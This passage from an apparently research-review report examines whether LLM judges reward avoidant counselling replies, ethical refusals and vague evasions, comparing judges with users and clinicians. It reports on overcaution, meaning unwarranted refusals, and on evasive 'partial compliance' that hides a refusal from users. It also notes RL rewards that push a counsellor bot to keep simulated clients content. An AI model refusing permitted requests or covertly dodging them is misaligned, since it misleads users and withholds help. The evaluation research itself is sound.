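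STREAMS-RL handles the client's objection well, although the model's own question provoked it. GPT-5.4's reply is abstract, and the client stays vague afterwards, but the reply does address what the client said. The excerpt is therefore better evidence of vagueness than of avoidance. Qin and colleagues are still right that real counselling keeps returning to particular people, places and events, and that a judge could mistake eloquence for depth.

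### Did the judge punish visible friction?

A judge could also favour conversations because the client seldom objects. Across the 19 models, those whose clients resisted more tended to get lower CTRS scores. The rank correlation is about −0.6 by the present author's calculation, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The judge may have penalised the resistance itself, but a simpler explanation is that poor counsellors provoke more resistance and deserve lower scores.

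Client resistance can't explain the whole score gap between general-purpose and counselling models. MiniMax-M2.5's clients resisted more than twice as often as SoulChat2's, yet MiniMax-M2.5 scored 7.86 and SoulChat2 scored 5.39. Something else must also have affected the judge's scores, which could be fluency, CBT skill or both.

The result is harder to interpret because DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients, judged the conversations and competed as a counsellor. It ranked itself fifth on the CTRS, but the client and judge may still share a weakness. If DeepSeek-v3.2 tends to treat a certain kind of reply as soothing, the clients it plays are likely to calm down, and it is likely to approve of the reply as a judge.

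STREAMS had its own advantage in the test because its training had taught it to do well with that sort of client. Its reinforcement learning rewarded the Thinker for raising the simulated client's emotion score and for moving the session forward, with the largest bonus for moving forward while the score was above 70. These rewards also encouraged STREAMS to keep clients content, much like the incentive that Qin and colleagues worry about in judges.

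The judge may have missed some of the problems avoidance caused because it didn't always receive the full conversation. Another LLM step shortened the transcripts before scoring, and it cut off conversations with resistant clients once they became repetitive and stopped progressing. If a counsellor kept dodging the same objection, much of the resulting stalemate could have been cut.

### What the experts' ratings show

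Four licensed CBT practitioners rated 30 conversations from each of six models: SoulChat2, Graph2Counsel and the four versions of STREAMS. They scored from 1 to 5 how well each model's strategies suited the client's resistance, whether it stayed on the core issues, and whether the counselling made progress afterwards. STREAMS-RG came first on all three. Qin and colleagues write that these ratings "directly contradict" the judge's rankings.

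The experts' ratings can't contradict the judge's high scores for general-purpose models, because the experts didn't rate any of those models on its own. For the six models they did rate, their ratings mostly matched the judge's. I calculate a rank correlation between the CTRS scores and the experts' strategy ratings of 0.89 if SoulChat2 is the first model in the ratings, and 0.77 if Graph2Counsel is. Both figures assume that the four STREAMS versions appear in the same order as elsewhere in the study. Random rankings of six models would produce a correlation of 0.77 or more about 5% of the time.

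Agreement was weaker on the experts' other two ratings, with a correlation of 0.49 or 0.60 for staying on the core issues and 0.49 or 0.31 for progress, again depending on the order of the first two models. EWTS-MI, which Qin and colleagues developed because they distrust LLM judges, matched the experts' strategy ratings no better than the judge's CTRS scores did on these models. Both measures had a correlation of 0.89 or 0.77 with those ratings.

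The STREAMS versions provide one hint that the judge gave too much weight to wording. They separately vary whether the Thinker was trained with reinforcement learning and whether GPT-5.4 or a small model wrote the replies.

| Version | Thinker had reinforcement learning | Writer of the replies | Judge's CTRS score | Experts' rating of strategy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAMS-SFT | No | Small model | 7.37 | 3.27 |
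| STREAMS-RL | Yes | Small model | 7.87 | 4.23 |
| STREAMS-SG | No | GPT-5.4 | 8.69 | 4.05 |
| STREAMS-RG | Yes | GPT-5.4 | 8.94 | 4.31 |

Having GPT-5.4 write the replies raised the judge's score by an average of 1.2 points, and training the Thinker with reinforcement learning raised it by 0.4. The experts' scores rose more from the training (0.6 points) than from GPT-5.4's writing (0.4). A judge that overvalued fluent wording would produce this pattern.

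This evidence is only a hint. Two of the judge's other four counsellor scores show the same pattern, but the remaining two favour the training, and one of these was lower when GPT-5.4 wrote the replies. GPT-5.4 may also have improved the substance of the replies along with their style. The experts still ranked first a system whose replies were written entirely by GPT-5.4, so its replies aren't necessarily a poor way to handle resistance, and may just need a better strategy to guide them.

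### When counsellors rated general-purpose models

Liu and colleagues had four general-purpose and four counselling models each talk with ResistClient, using 100 client profiles. Four professional counsellors scored the conversations from 0 to 3. On strategy effectiveness, which means responding suitably to resistance, the general-purpose models averaged 1.92 and the counselling models 1.89. GPT-5.1 scored 2.04 and SoulChat2.0 scored 2.14.

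GPT-5.1 is older than GPT-5.4, so the comparison between those two studies is loose. But three other models appear in both studies, which allows a closer comparison.

| Model | LLM judge's CTRS score (Qin and colleagues) | Counsellors' rating of strategy, 0–3 (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 8.33 | 1.93 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 5.39 | 2.14 |
| MeChat | 1.94 | 1.61 |

The judge and the counsellors both rated MeChat the weakest of the three. The judge rated DeepSeek-v3.2 above SoulChat2.0 by almost as much as it rated SoulChat2.0 above MeChat, but the counsellors rated DeepSeek-v3.2 slightly below SoulChat2.0. This is the best evidence in either study that an LLM judge overrated a general-purpose model.

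Several differences between the studies could also explain it. The CTRS measures skill in CBT, and a human using it might also have preferred DeepSeek-v3.2. DeepSeek-v3.2 was judging its own conversations. ResistClient learned partly from practice conversations with SoulChat2.0, which may have given SoulChat2.0 an easier client. Liu and colleagues also told every counsellor model to look for signs of resistance and adjust to them, which may have helped general-purpose models follow a better strategy than usual. The difference of 0.21 between average ratings was reported without a margin of error and could be due to chance.

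Together, the studies suggest that a general-purpose model's high score from an LLM judge isn't good evidence that it handles resistance better than a specialised model. They don't show that general-purpose models handle resistance worse or avoid it more. The counsellors' score for "drift", which covers repetitive replies and failure to address the client's concerns, is the closest thing to a human rating of avoidance. GPT-5.1 scored 1.58 and SoulChat2.0 scored 1.56, where lower is better.

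The practitioners in Qin and colleagues' study had already rated 180 conversations. Having them rate another 30 between GPT-5.4 and the same resistant clients would have directly tested the claim about general-purpose models.

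## Do judges reward refusals and evasive answers more than people do?

Refusals are the easiest form of avoidance to study at scale, because a chatbot that refuses usually says so. LLM judges rate refusals that give an ethical reason more favorably than ordinary users do, though the gap seems smaller with newer judges. The evidence on vague, evasive answers is mixed, and some of it suggests that people rate them more favorably than LLM judges do.

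### How users and judges rated the same refusals

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares LLM judges with users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply or a tie. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of replies that users had voted on, all from single-prompt conversations.

Pasch identified refusals with a small language model that was trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies and classified replies with 88% accuracy. Ethical refusals cite harm, illegality or morality, while technical refusals cite a limitation of the system, such as having no access to current news. Replies that answer the question but add a warning count as disclaimers, and judges treated those much as users did.

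| Type of refusal | Evaluator | Win | Loss | Tie | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | −32 points |
| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | −12 points |
| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | −23 points |
| Technical | Users | 16% | 46% | 39% | −20 points |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | −20 points |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | −29 points |

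The last column comes from regressions that compare refusals with ordinary replies. The regressions adjust for the length of each reply, the length of the competing reply, and how similar both are to the prompt.

The judges penalised ethical refusals less than users did, which Pasch calls "moderation bias". "Reward" is too strong a word for this, because ethical refusals still lost more often than they won with both judges.

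Technical refusals serve as a comparison group because, like ethical refusals, they are short, often apologetic, and leave the user without an answer. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as much as users did, and Llama 3 70B penalised them more. The judges' leniency towards ethical refusals therefore seems to depend on the ethical reason rather than on a general tolerance of unhelpful replies. Pasch suspects that the judges' own safety training is the cause, but did not test that explanation.

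The two kinds of refusal follow different kinds of request, so the comparison is imperfect. When someone asks for something harmful, the competing reply may provide it, and a judge may be penalizing that reply rather than rewarding the refusal. The regressions account for whether the other chatbot refused, but not for how harmful its answer was.

Ties also exaggerate the gap. Users declared a tie in 41% of the comparisons that involved an ethical refusal, more than twice as often as either judge, so the judges recorded more wins and losses. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama 3 70B. The gaps between the judges and users shrink from 23 and 19 points to 12 and 6. Moderation bias still appears under this scoring, because both judges rate ethical refusals higher than users do but technical refusals slightly lower.

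### Who is right about refusals?

Pasch deliberately takes no position on whether the users or the judges are right. A vote in Chatbot Arena records whether someone liked a reply, and a person who asks for hate speech will probably dislike even a good refusal. A judge that matched these votes perfectly could therefore favour harmful answers. But users also send harmless requests that a chatbot wrongly refuses, and a judge that is lenient towards refusals would not penalise those mistakes.

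The votes provide little evidence about distressed or hostile users. A single exchange can't show how a judge treats a chatbot that keeps refusing to discuss a user's despair. The alternative to refusing there is to ask about the user's safety, not to hand over dangerous information. Pasch's data don't separate out such cases.

Judges also respond to the wording of a refusal when the reply doesn't refuse. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of replies to 576 safety-related prompts and left the rest of each reply unchanged. They then asked 11 judges whether the original or the apologetic version was safer, and the correct answer was always a tie.

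GPT-4o preferred the apologetic version by 83 percentage points, and Llama 3 70B by 66. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test that compared replies from different chatbots. Adding an apology raised a chatbot's win rate by 13 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 6 with Llama 3 70B. One of the 11 judges, Command R, preferred replies without the apology.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked judges about safety, and the effect might be smaller if they had asked which reply was better. Apologies also can't explain all of moderation bias, because technical refusals often contain them too. The experiment still shows that a judge can respond to the wording of a refusal and overlook what follows it.

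### Do newer judges show the same bias?

GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B both date from 2024. The closest thing to a replication with newer models is *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026). GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged 27,734 pairs of replies that people had already compared. The study left out prompts with an objectively correct answer and kept only the first turn of each conversation.

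Wedgwood and colleagues trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two replies in a pair, rather than labelling refusals in advance. A language model then described each difference in words. One difference was whether a reply fulfils a harmful request or refuses it on safety or ethical grounds. The researchers estimated how much each difference changes a reply's chance of winning, adjusting for length.

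Fulfilling a harmful request helped a reply about six percentage points less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with GPT-5.1 than with people. When requests were only potentially sensitive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards refusal about four points more than people did, and the other two judges differed less from people.

The bias runs in the same direction as in Pasch's study, but the gaps are smaller. In Pasch's regressions, the penalty for an ethical refusal was 20 points lower with GPT-4o than with users and 9 points lower with Llama 3 70B. The comparison suggests that the bias varies from judge to judge. It is not firm evidence that the bias has shrunk, because the two studies measure refusal differently and a network that detects refusals imperfectly would understate the gap.

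Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on legal advice from Reddit. GPT-5.1 favoured detailed advice over replies that merely told the user to contact the police, by about 16 points more than Reddit users did. Sending someone to the police can be a way of deflecting the question, but this result is an uncertain counterexample because GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of the pairs. Chance agreement would be 50%, so the labels may be reversed, or Reddit votes may reflect something other than the quality of the advice.

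Ethical refusals are still common enough for the bias to matter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analysed 3,200 replies and found that most of the models tested justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user.

A clear definition may help judges agree with people. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1 and human annotators used the same definition of an unwarranted refusal and ranked three training methods in the same order. The annotators found refusal rates of 21.5%, 15.0% and 10.0%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since two random rankings of three methods would match one time in six.

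### People prefer a vague answer to an open refusal

A chatbot can also avoid a request without saying so. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with open refusals. They asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight replies each, which GPT-4o had written in advance using five strategies. Each participant received harmless-sounding questions, such as how to make a fire without matches, and a benign or malicious motive to imagine having.

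The table shows how four of the strategies changed ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer. Full answers scored 5.52 for satisfaction and 2.30 for frustration.

| Strategy | What the reply does | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without giving a reason | −3.45 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 |
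| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | −2.74 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | Appears cooperative, stays vague and never mentions refusing | −1.41 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance is very close to what this report calls fluent avoidance, and people much preferred it to any open refusal. Participants may not have realised what they were missing. They rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although it was the only one of the four strategies that hid the refusal. A high rating from a user is therefore poor evidence that a reply dealt with the request.

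Zheng, Hu and colleagues then had GPT-4o and five reward models score the same strategies. Developers train a reward model on preference data to give each reply a single score, then use those scores to train chatbots. The six evaluators often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four refusal strategies. When the user's motive was malicious, several ranked direct refusal first.

If automatic evaluators generally favored smooth evasion, we would expect the opposite result. However, the conclusion describes the six evaluators as a group, and only one was an LLM judge. The paper also reports that, for harmless-sounding questions, evaluators moved away from full and partial compliance once they saw a malicious motive. They may therefore have rated vague answers fairly well when nothing seemed wrong.

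The vague replies weren't necessarily bad, either. If the user had a malicious motive, withholding the details was right, and doing it politely may have been best. The same vagueness would be a serious fault in a reply to a user who hints at suicide.

### When judges prefer the vague answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested vagueness more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 100 questions about research on language technology, one making a few specific claims and the other making many broad ones. In their example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being.

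Three people compared each pair of answers, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the vague answer more often than people did. The judges' choices differed most from people's on vagueness and length. The judges also chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

GPT-4o was a judge in both this study and *Let Them Down Easy!*, so the choice of judge doesn't fully explain why the results conflict. The vague replies also differed. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, vague answers touched on more points than specific ones, and a judge could score that as thoroughness. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, vague replies left out information that the full answers provided. Judges may reward long, wide-ranging evasions but not those with little content.

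Cautious wording doesn't help with every judge. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), two very small models marked down hedged answers to job interview questions. One answer about team conflict suggested mediating and trying to understand different perspectives, and Gemma 2 2B faulted it for a lack of assertiveness. Few people would choose models this small to grade sensitive conversations, but the example shows that a judge can also err by penalising tact.

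### Can judges find an evasive turn?

A judge might prefer an evasive reply because it fails to detect the evasion. *RankJudge* tests this by planting one flaw in one turn of an otherwise sound conversation about a research paper or a company's financial filing. There are seven types of flaw, and a judge earns credit only if it correctly identifies the flawed conversation, the turn and the type.

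An evasive turn looks thorough and knowledgeable but doesn't give users what they asked for. It may give a precise figure for a minor result but only a vague description of the main finding, or it may drift into related material. The instructions require a flawed turn to match the others in tone and length, so a judge can't identify it by style alone.

*RankJudge* rates judges and conversation pairs on one scale, similar to chess ratings. A judge with rating $R_j$ succeeds on a pair with difficulty $R_q$ with probability

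$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_q - R_j)/400}}$$

The 21 judges' scores ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unnecessary refusals and fabricated answers were the easiest flaws to catch, each with a median difficulty of 849. Failing to ask for clarification was the hardest to catch, at 1525, followed by disorganised answers at 1475. Evasion fell between the easiest and hardest flaws.

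For a pair with a difficulty of 849, the formula gives gpt-oss-20b a 38% chance of success and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost 100%. At a difficulty of 1525, the chances fall to 1% and 92%. The choice of judge therefore matters more for subtle flaws than for open refusals.

Judges often fail to notice a missing question, which is a bad sign for sensitive conversations, where a good reply often depends on asking one. Poor labels may explain some of this, though. Human reviewers removed 17 pairs as ambiguous or mislabelled, and 11 of those involved a missing question.

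Weak judges also applied the evasion label far too often. The worst overused it by 41.6 percentage points, mostly on turns with other flaws, such as refusals and missing clarifications. A judge that called every flaw evasion would label every evasive turn correctly, so a judge's accuracy on evasive turns means little unless we also know how often it wrongly labels other flaws as evasion. Gemini 3.1 Pro used each label at a rate within two percentage points of the true share.

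Judges were worse at reflecting the difference in their scores. *RankJudge* had them rate each conversation in a sample of 100 pairs separately, from 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than four points higher on average than the flawed ones. The gap was less than one point for the three weakest judges.

These results show what judges can detect when told to look for a flaw. People only checked the quality of the pairs, so we can't tell from the results whether judges favour evasion more than people do. The simulated users were asking about documents, and although some were sceptical or misinformed, none were in distress. The type of user made little difference to how hard the flaws were to find.

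### Why refusal and evasion need separate tests

A judge could recognise that a warm reply is vague and still choose it if it gives more weight to warmth. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of replies overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and specificity. Even when two judges preferred different replies, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which reply had more of a given quality. Their overall preferences often differed because they weighted the qualities differently. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

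Ethical refusals are usually obvious, so the main problem is probably how much weight the judge gives them. If an answer is smoothly evasive, the judge may also fail to notice that anything is missing. Testing whether a judge can identify refusals would therefore reveal little about moderation bias, and a judge that handles refusals well could still miss evasive answers.

LLM judges can also mistake substantive answers for refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three annotators reviewed 500 replies that an LLM judge had labelled as refusals and found that 136 contained a substantive answer. The judge was especially likely to mislabel long, hedged replies that wandered off topic. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the judge agreed with people on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of tasks, but it sometimes accepted an answer merely because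 it included a warning.

Current evidence gives no reason to expect judges to treat refusal and evasion alike. Moderation bias applies to refusals that give an ethical reason but not to technical ones. The preference for vague answers appears in some comparisons and reverses in others. If a test scored the two together, a judge that was too lenient on ethical refusals and too harsh on tactful, cautious replies could appear unbiased.

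## How do judges' scores compare with clinicians' when users are distressed?

LLM judges usually score replies to distressed users higher than clinicians do. They are better at ranking chatbots than at grading single replies. Their agreement with people about safety ranges from poor to good, depending on the rubric and how many unsafe replies the test contains. Most of the studies behind these findings did not separate replies that avoid the user's problem from replies that engage with it, so they can't show whether judges are especially lenient towards avoidance.

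### How far above the experts do judges score?

The clearest measurement uses the revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a test designed for people. It contains 24 remarks by a depressed or suicidal patient, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. In one item, the patient doubts that anyone cares whether they live or die, and the clinician either remarks that the patient seems to feel isolated or asks why the patient thinks no one cares. Test-takers rate each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate), and do well if their ratings are close to those of a panel of suicide experts.

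McBain, Cantor and colleagues gave the test to three models in mid-2024 (*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, 2025). On average, GPT-4o rated the replies 0.87 points higher than the experts did, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.73 higher and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61 higher. The experts' average rating was slightly negative (−0.20), while all three models' averages were positive. But the models' ratings correlated strongly with the experts', at 0.93 for GPT-4o, 0.81 for Gemini and 0.96 for Claude.

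Human counsellors make errors of similar size. The SIRI-2 score adds up a test-taker's differences from the experts, so lower is better. Claude scored 36.7, GPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 54.5. In an earlier study, master's-level counsellors scored 54.7 before training in suicide intervention and 41.0 after it. So a lenient model can be closer to the experts than many professionals are. The test dates from 1997, however, and parts of it may have been in the models' training data, which could have improved their scores.

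*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) measured leniency on a much larger scale. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, contains 1,000 messages from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine replies from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, without knowing who had written them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini then rated them using the same rubric. Each conversation has only one message and one reply, so the results can't show how judges treat a chatbot that keeps dodging a subject.

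The table gives the range across the four judges. The third column shows how far the judges' averages were from the experts'. The fourth gives an agreement coefficient for each model's average score, which ignores whether a judge scores consistently higher or lower than the experts. The correlations in the last column are calculated from the errors, averages and spreads that Badawi and colleagues report for single replies.

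| Attribute | Experts' average | Judges minus experts | Agreement on model averages | Correlation on single replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.7 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.85–0.95 | 0.53–0.61 |
| Informativeness | 4.0 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.54–0.62 |
| Helpfulness | 3.9 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.73–0.90 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Empathy | 4.0 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.84–0.91 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Understanding | 4.5 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.36–0.87 | 0.33–0.46 |
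| Relevance | 4.5 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.31–0.73 | 0.33–0.44 |
| Safety | 4.7 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.26–0.69 | 0.36–0.52 |

The judges were lenient in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute, and both exceptions were for informativeness. On average, they were most lenient on empathy. In one conversation, for example, the user describes constant worry and negative thoughts, including about being fat. The human ratings for empathy were 3 for seven of the ten replies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one reply a 4 and the other nine a 5.

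An LLM judge was also more lenient than clinicians with a newer chatbot. In *Mind Companion*, Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) compared therapists' actual replies to emotional moments in real therapy sessions with GPT-5.2's replies to the same moments. Eleven mental health professionals, all but one licensed, rated ten pairs of replies from 1 to 7, and o3-mini rated the same pairs. The professionals gave GPT-5.2 an overall score of 5.30, and o3-mini gave it 6.65. The therapists' replies scored 3.52 with the professionals and 4.47 with o3-mini.

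The judge differed most from the experts on whether a reply contained anything counterproductive. On that scale, where 7 means no such fault, the judge gave all ten of GPT-5.2's replies a 7, while the experts' average was 5.10. It also scored the therapists higher than the experts did, by a similar margin (5.40 against 3.38). In this small sample, the judge was worse at finding faults than at recognising strengths.

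Leniency, as a percentage of each scale's range, was 10% to 14% on the SIRI-2, 15% to 20% for empathy in MentalAlign-70k, and 22.5% for GPT-5.2's overall score in *Mind Companion*. The studies used different judges and rubrics, so these differences aren't evidence that leniency is growing.

LLM judges are sometimes harsher than human raters. In *EmplifAI*, She, Pereira and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score dialogues that several models wrote in Japanese to support people with chronic illnesses. For general empathy, the judge gave o3-pro's dialogues a perfect 5, compared with 4.03 from human raters. But it gave dialogues from a small Japanese model, LLM-jp, only 2.47, compared with 3.27 from people. The judge exaggerated the difference between strong and weak models, so subtracting a constant from its scores to correct for leniency would have increased its errors on the weak ones.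 The human raters were crowd workers, and clinicians might have scored the dialogues differently.

### Ranking chatbots is easier than grading replies

If a judge added the same amount to every score, its leniency would barely affect comparisons between chatbots. In MentalAlign-70k, the judges and experts mostly agreed on which models were better. Both put Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the top three and Qwen-3-4B last. The main disagreement was over Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the experts ranked seventh of nine and the judges ranked fourth. The judges' average score for it was 0.62 points above the experts', compared with a gap of 0.13 for GPT-4o.

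A judge can agree closely with clinicians on models' average scores but poorly on individual replies. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations before calculating the agreement coefficients. If a judge scores one reply a point too high and another a point too low, the errors cancel out in the average. For guidance scores, the agreement coefficients for model averages are 0.85 to 0.95, but the correlations for single replies are only 0.53 to 0.61.

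When Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored replies for understanding, its average was only 0.03 points above the experts', but its typical error on a single reply (the root mean square) was 1.04 points. Giving every reply the experts' average score would have produced a smaller typical error, 0.88 points. A company could use such a judge to compare two chatbots over many conversations, but it couldn't rely on the judge to find individual conversations in which a chatbot misunderstood someone.

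Differences among the experts may account for some of the errors. Badawi and colleagues report that each conversation took 5 to 10 minutes to review and the whole task took about 80 to 170 hours, which fits one expert per conversation. They don't report how closely the experts agreed. If the experts differed a lot, even an excellent judge would have matched their scores for single replies poorly.

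*Mind Companion* found better agreement on individual replies, with rank correlations between the judge and the experts of 0.72 to 0.86 for the four qualities scored from 1 to 7. The judge also ranked GPT-5.2's replies above the therapists', as the experts did, but with only two sources to rank, it had a 50% chance of matching them by guessing. GPT-5.2's replies were much longer, averaging 84 words against the therapists' 30 across the full set of 320 moments. Kamber and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have preferred the longer, more structured replies for reasons other than their therapeutic quality. If people and judges share that preference, they can agree with each other without either judging therapeutic quality correctly.

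Judges have particular trouble telling good replies from very good ones. In *EmplifAI*, the judge's scores for DeepSeek's dialogues correlated with people's at 0.59 to 0.79, depending on the quality rated. The judge gave o3-pro a 5 on almost every rating. On the four qualities where its scores for o3-pro varied at all, the correlations with people's scores were close to zero, between −0.04 and 0.16. People also rated o3-pro slightly below DeepSeek for harmlessness and for giving the patient a sense of security, while the judge scored o3-pro much higher on both. This matters more as chatbots improve, because a judge that gives every polished reply the top score can't identify those with hidden faults.

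### Why do the results for safety conflict?

Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges can't yet assess safety reliably, but their figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The experts considered nearly all the replies safe, and the nine models' average safety scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. When models differ so little, even small errors can change their order and produce a low agreement coefficient. After adjusting for how much higher or lower each judge consistently scored than the experts, all four judges' averages were closer to the experts' for safety than for guidance.

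The results for safety are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians on model averages runs from 0.12 to 0.86, which covers almost everything from useless to good. Badawi and colleagues summarise absolute agreement, which also counts whether judges score higher or lower than clinicians overall, as 0.12 to 0.28 for safety and relevance, but that range leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached 0.60 for safety and 0.74 for relevance. MentalAlign-70k contains few dangerous replies, so it provides little evidence about whether judges would catch one. Relevance has a similar problem, since most replies were on topic and scored near the top of the scale.

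*CounselBench* (2025) provides more direct evidence. According to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, licensed professionals assessed answers from models including GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to real patients' questions. They often flagged safety risks, especially unauthorised medical advice. LLM judges systematically overrated the answers and overlooked safety problems that the professionals identified. This failure is serious, but it differs from rewarding avoidance, because a chatbot that gives unauthorised medical advice has said too much, and a more evasive answer might have been safer.

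Newer judges may have similar trouble. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested three frontier models as judges of mental health conversations and found none reliable for grading safety. It also warns against simply averaging their scores. The models were compared with only one psychologist, so some of their apparent errors could be points on which psychologists disagree.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It simulated 16-turn conversations in which a user's distress grew to include thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. In a matched set of conversations, the user also held a delusion, such as that the chatbot was conscious. The judge, a fairly small model called Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored each reply with up to three earlier turns as context. Five trained annotators scored 180 turns, most of them rated by at least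 two people.

| What the rubric asks about | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a delusion | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Enabling harm | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Directing the user to help | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Validating emotions | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Encouraging the user to say more | 0.39 | 0.33 |

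On the three safety questions, the judge agreed with the annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Agreement with the judge was much lower on the four empathy questions, but the annotators also disagreed with one another about those. On two of them, the judge agreed with the annotators more than they agreed among themselves. Low agreement on an empathy question may therefore mean that the question has no settled answer, in which case a better judge wouldn't help much.

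The judge in *Lost in Delusion* had clearer differences to detect than the judges in MentalAlign-70k. With delusional users, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while three smaller models did so in 53% to 61%. The judge also answered narrower questions, such as whether a reply directs someone to professional or social support, which is easier to decide than whether the reply is "safe". However, the study's annotators weren't necessarily clinicians, and agreement coefficients don't show whether the judge's remaining errors were lenient or harsh.

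*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), a study of replies to users with psychosis, also favours narrow questions. It notes that an earlier study of mental health conversations found very little agreement between judges and people, and suggests that a 10-point scale and overly broad criteria may explain this. It uses yes/no questions about a single condition instead. The good agreement with clinicians on VERA-MH's suicide questions also fits this explanation.

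Asking yes/no questions isn't enough by itself to bring a judge's scores close to people's. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, had GPT-4o judge 800 replies to messages about suicide, self-harm or despair. When GPT-4o answered five briefly worded yes/no questions, its total scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.15, compared with 0.27 when it gave a single overall score from 0 to 5. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the prompt explained each question in detail and included examples of experts' reasoning. Even then, GPT-4o tended to give higher scores than people did.

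### Leniency or a reward for avoidance?

To show that judges reward avoidance, a study has to find that they overrate avoidant replies more than engaged ones. Suppose experts give an engaged reply a 4 and an avoidant reply a 2. A judge that gives them 4.7 and 2.7 is lenient, but it penalises avoidance as much as the experts do. A judge that gives them 3.9 and 3.3 is less lenient on average, but it overrates the avoidant reply by 1.3 points and shrinks the gap between the two replies from 2 points to 0.6.

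None of MentalAlign-70k, the SIRI-2 study and *Mind Companion* sorted replies in this way. Some of their rubrics might not penalise avoidance even when experts apply them. The safety scale in MentalAlign-70k covers questionable content and missing disclaimers, but not asking the user about danger, so both an expert and an LLM judge could give a high safety score to a warm reply that ignored a hint at suicide.

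The study by Cai and colleagues comes closest to a test, because its rubric gives points for things that an avoidant reply leaves out. A reply earns one point for exploring the user's concerns with open questions and another for asking about self-harm, suicide or violence. Cai and colleagues examined the judge's errors by hand and found that it credited superficial, stock phrases as empathy. It also gave points for exploration to chatbots that hadn't asked about the user's thoughts or feelings. Sometimes it gave a point for risk assessment because the chatbot had considered the danger in its internal reasoning, even though the final reply didn't mention it. The judge erred more often on messages about suicide than on those about self-harm or despair.

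In one example, a 13-year-old girl writes that she hurts herself at night and hides her feelings. The chatbot calls her symptoms serious signs and recommends a counsellor or therapist. The judge gives the reply the point for risk assessment on the grounds that it indirectly shows concern for her safety. The rubric requires specific questions about the risk, but the judge's explanation doesn't mention any. Recommending help isn't wholly avoidant, but the judge seems to have accepted a general expression of concern in place of a question.

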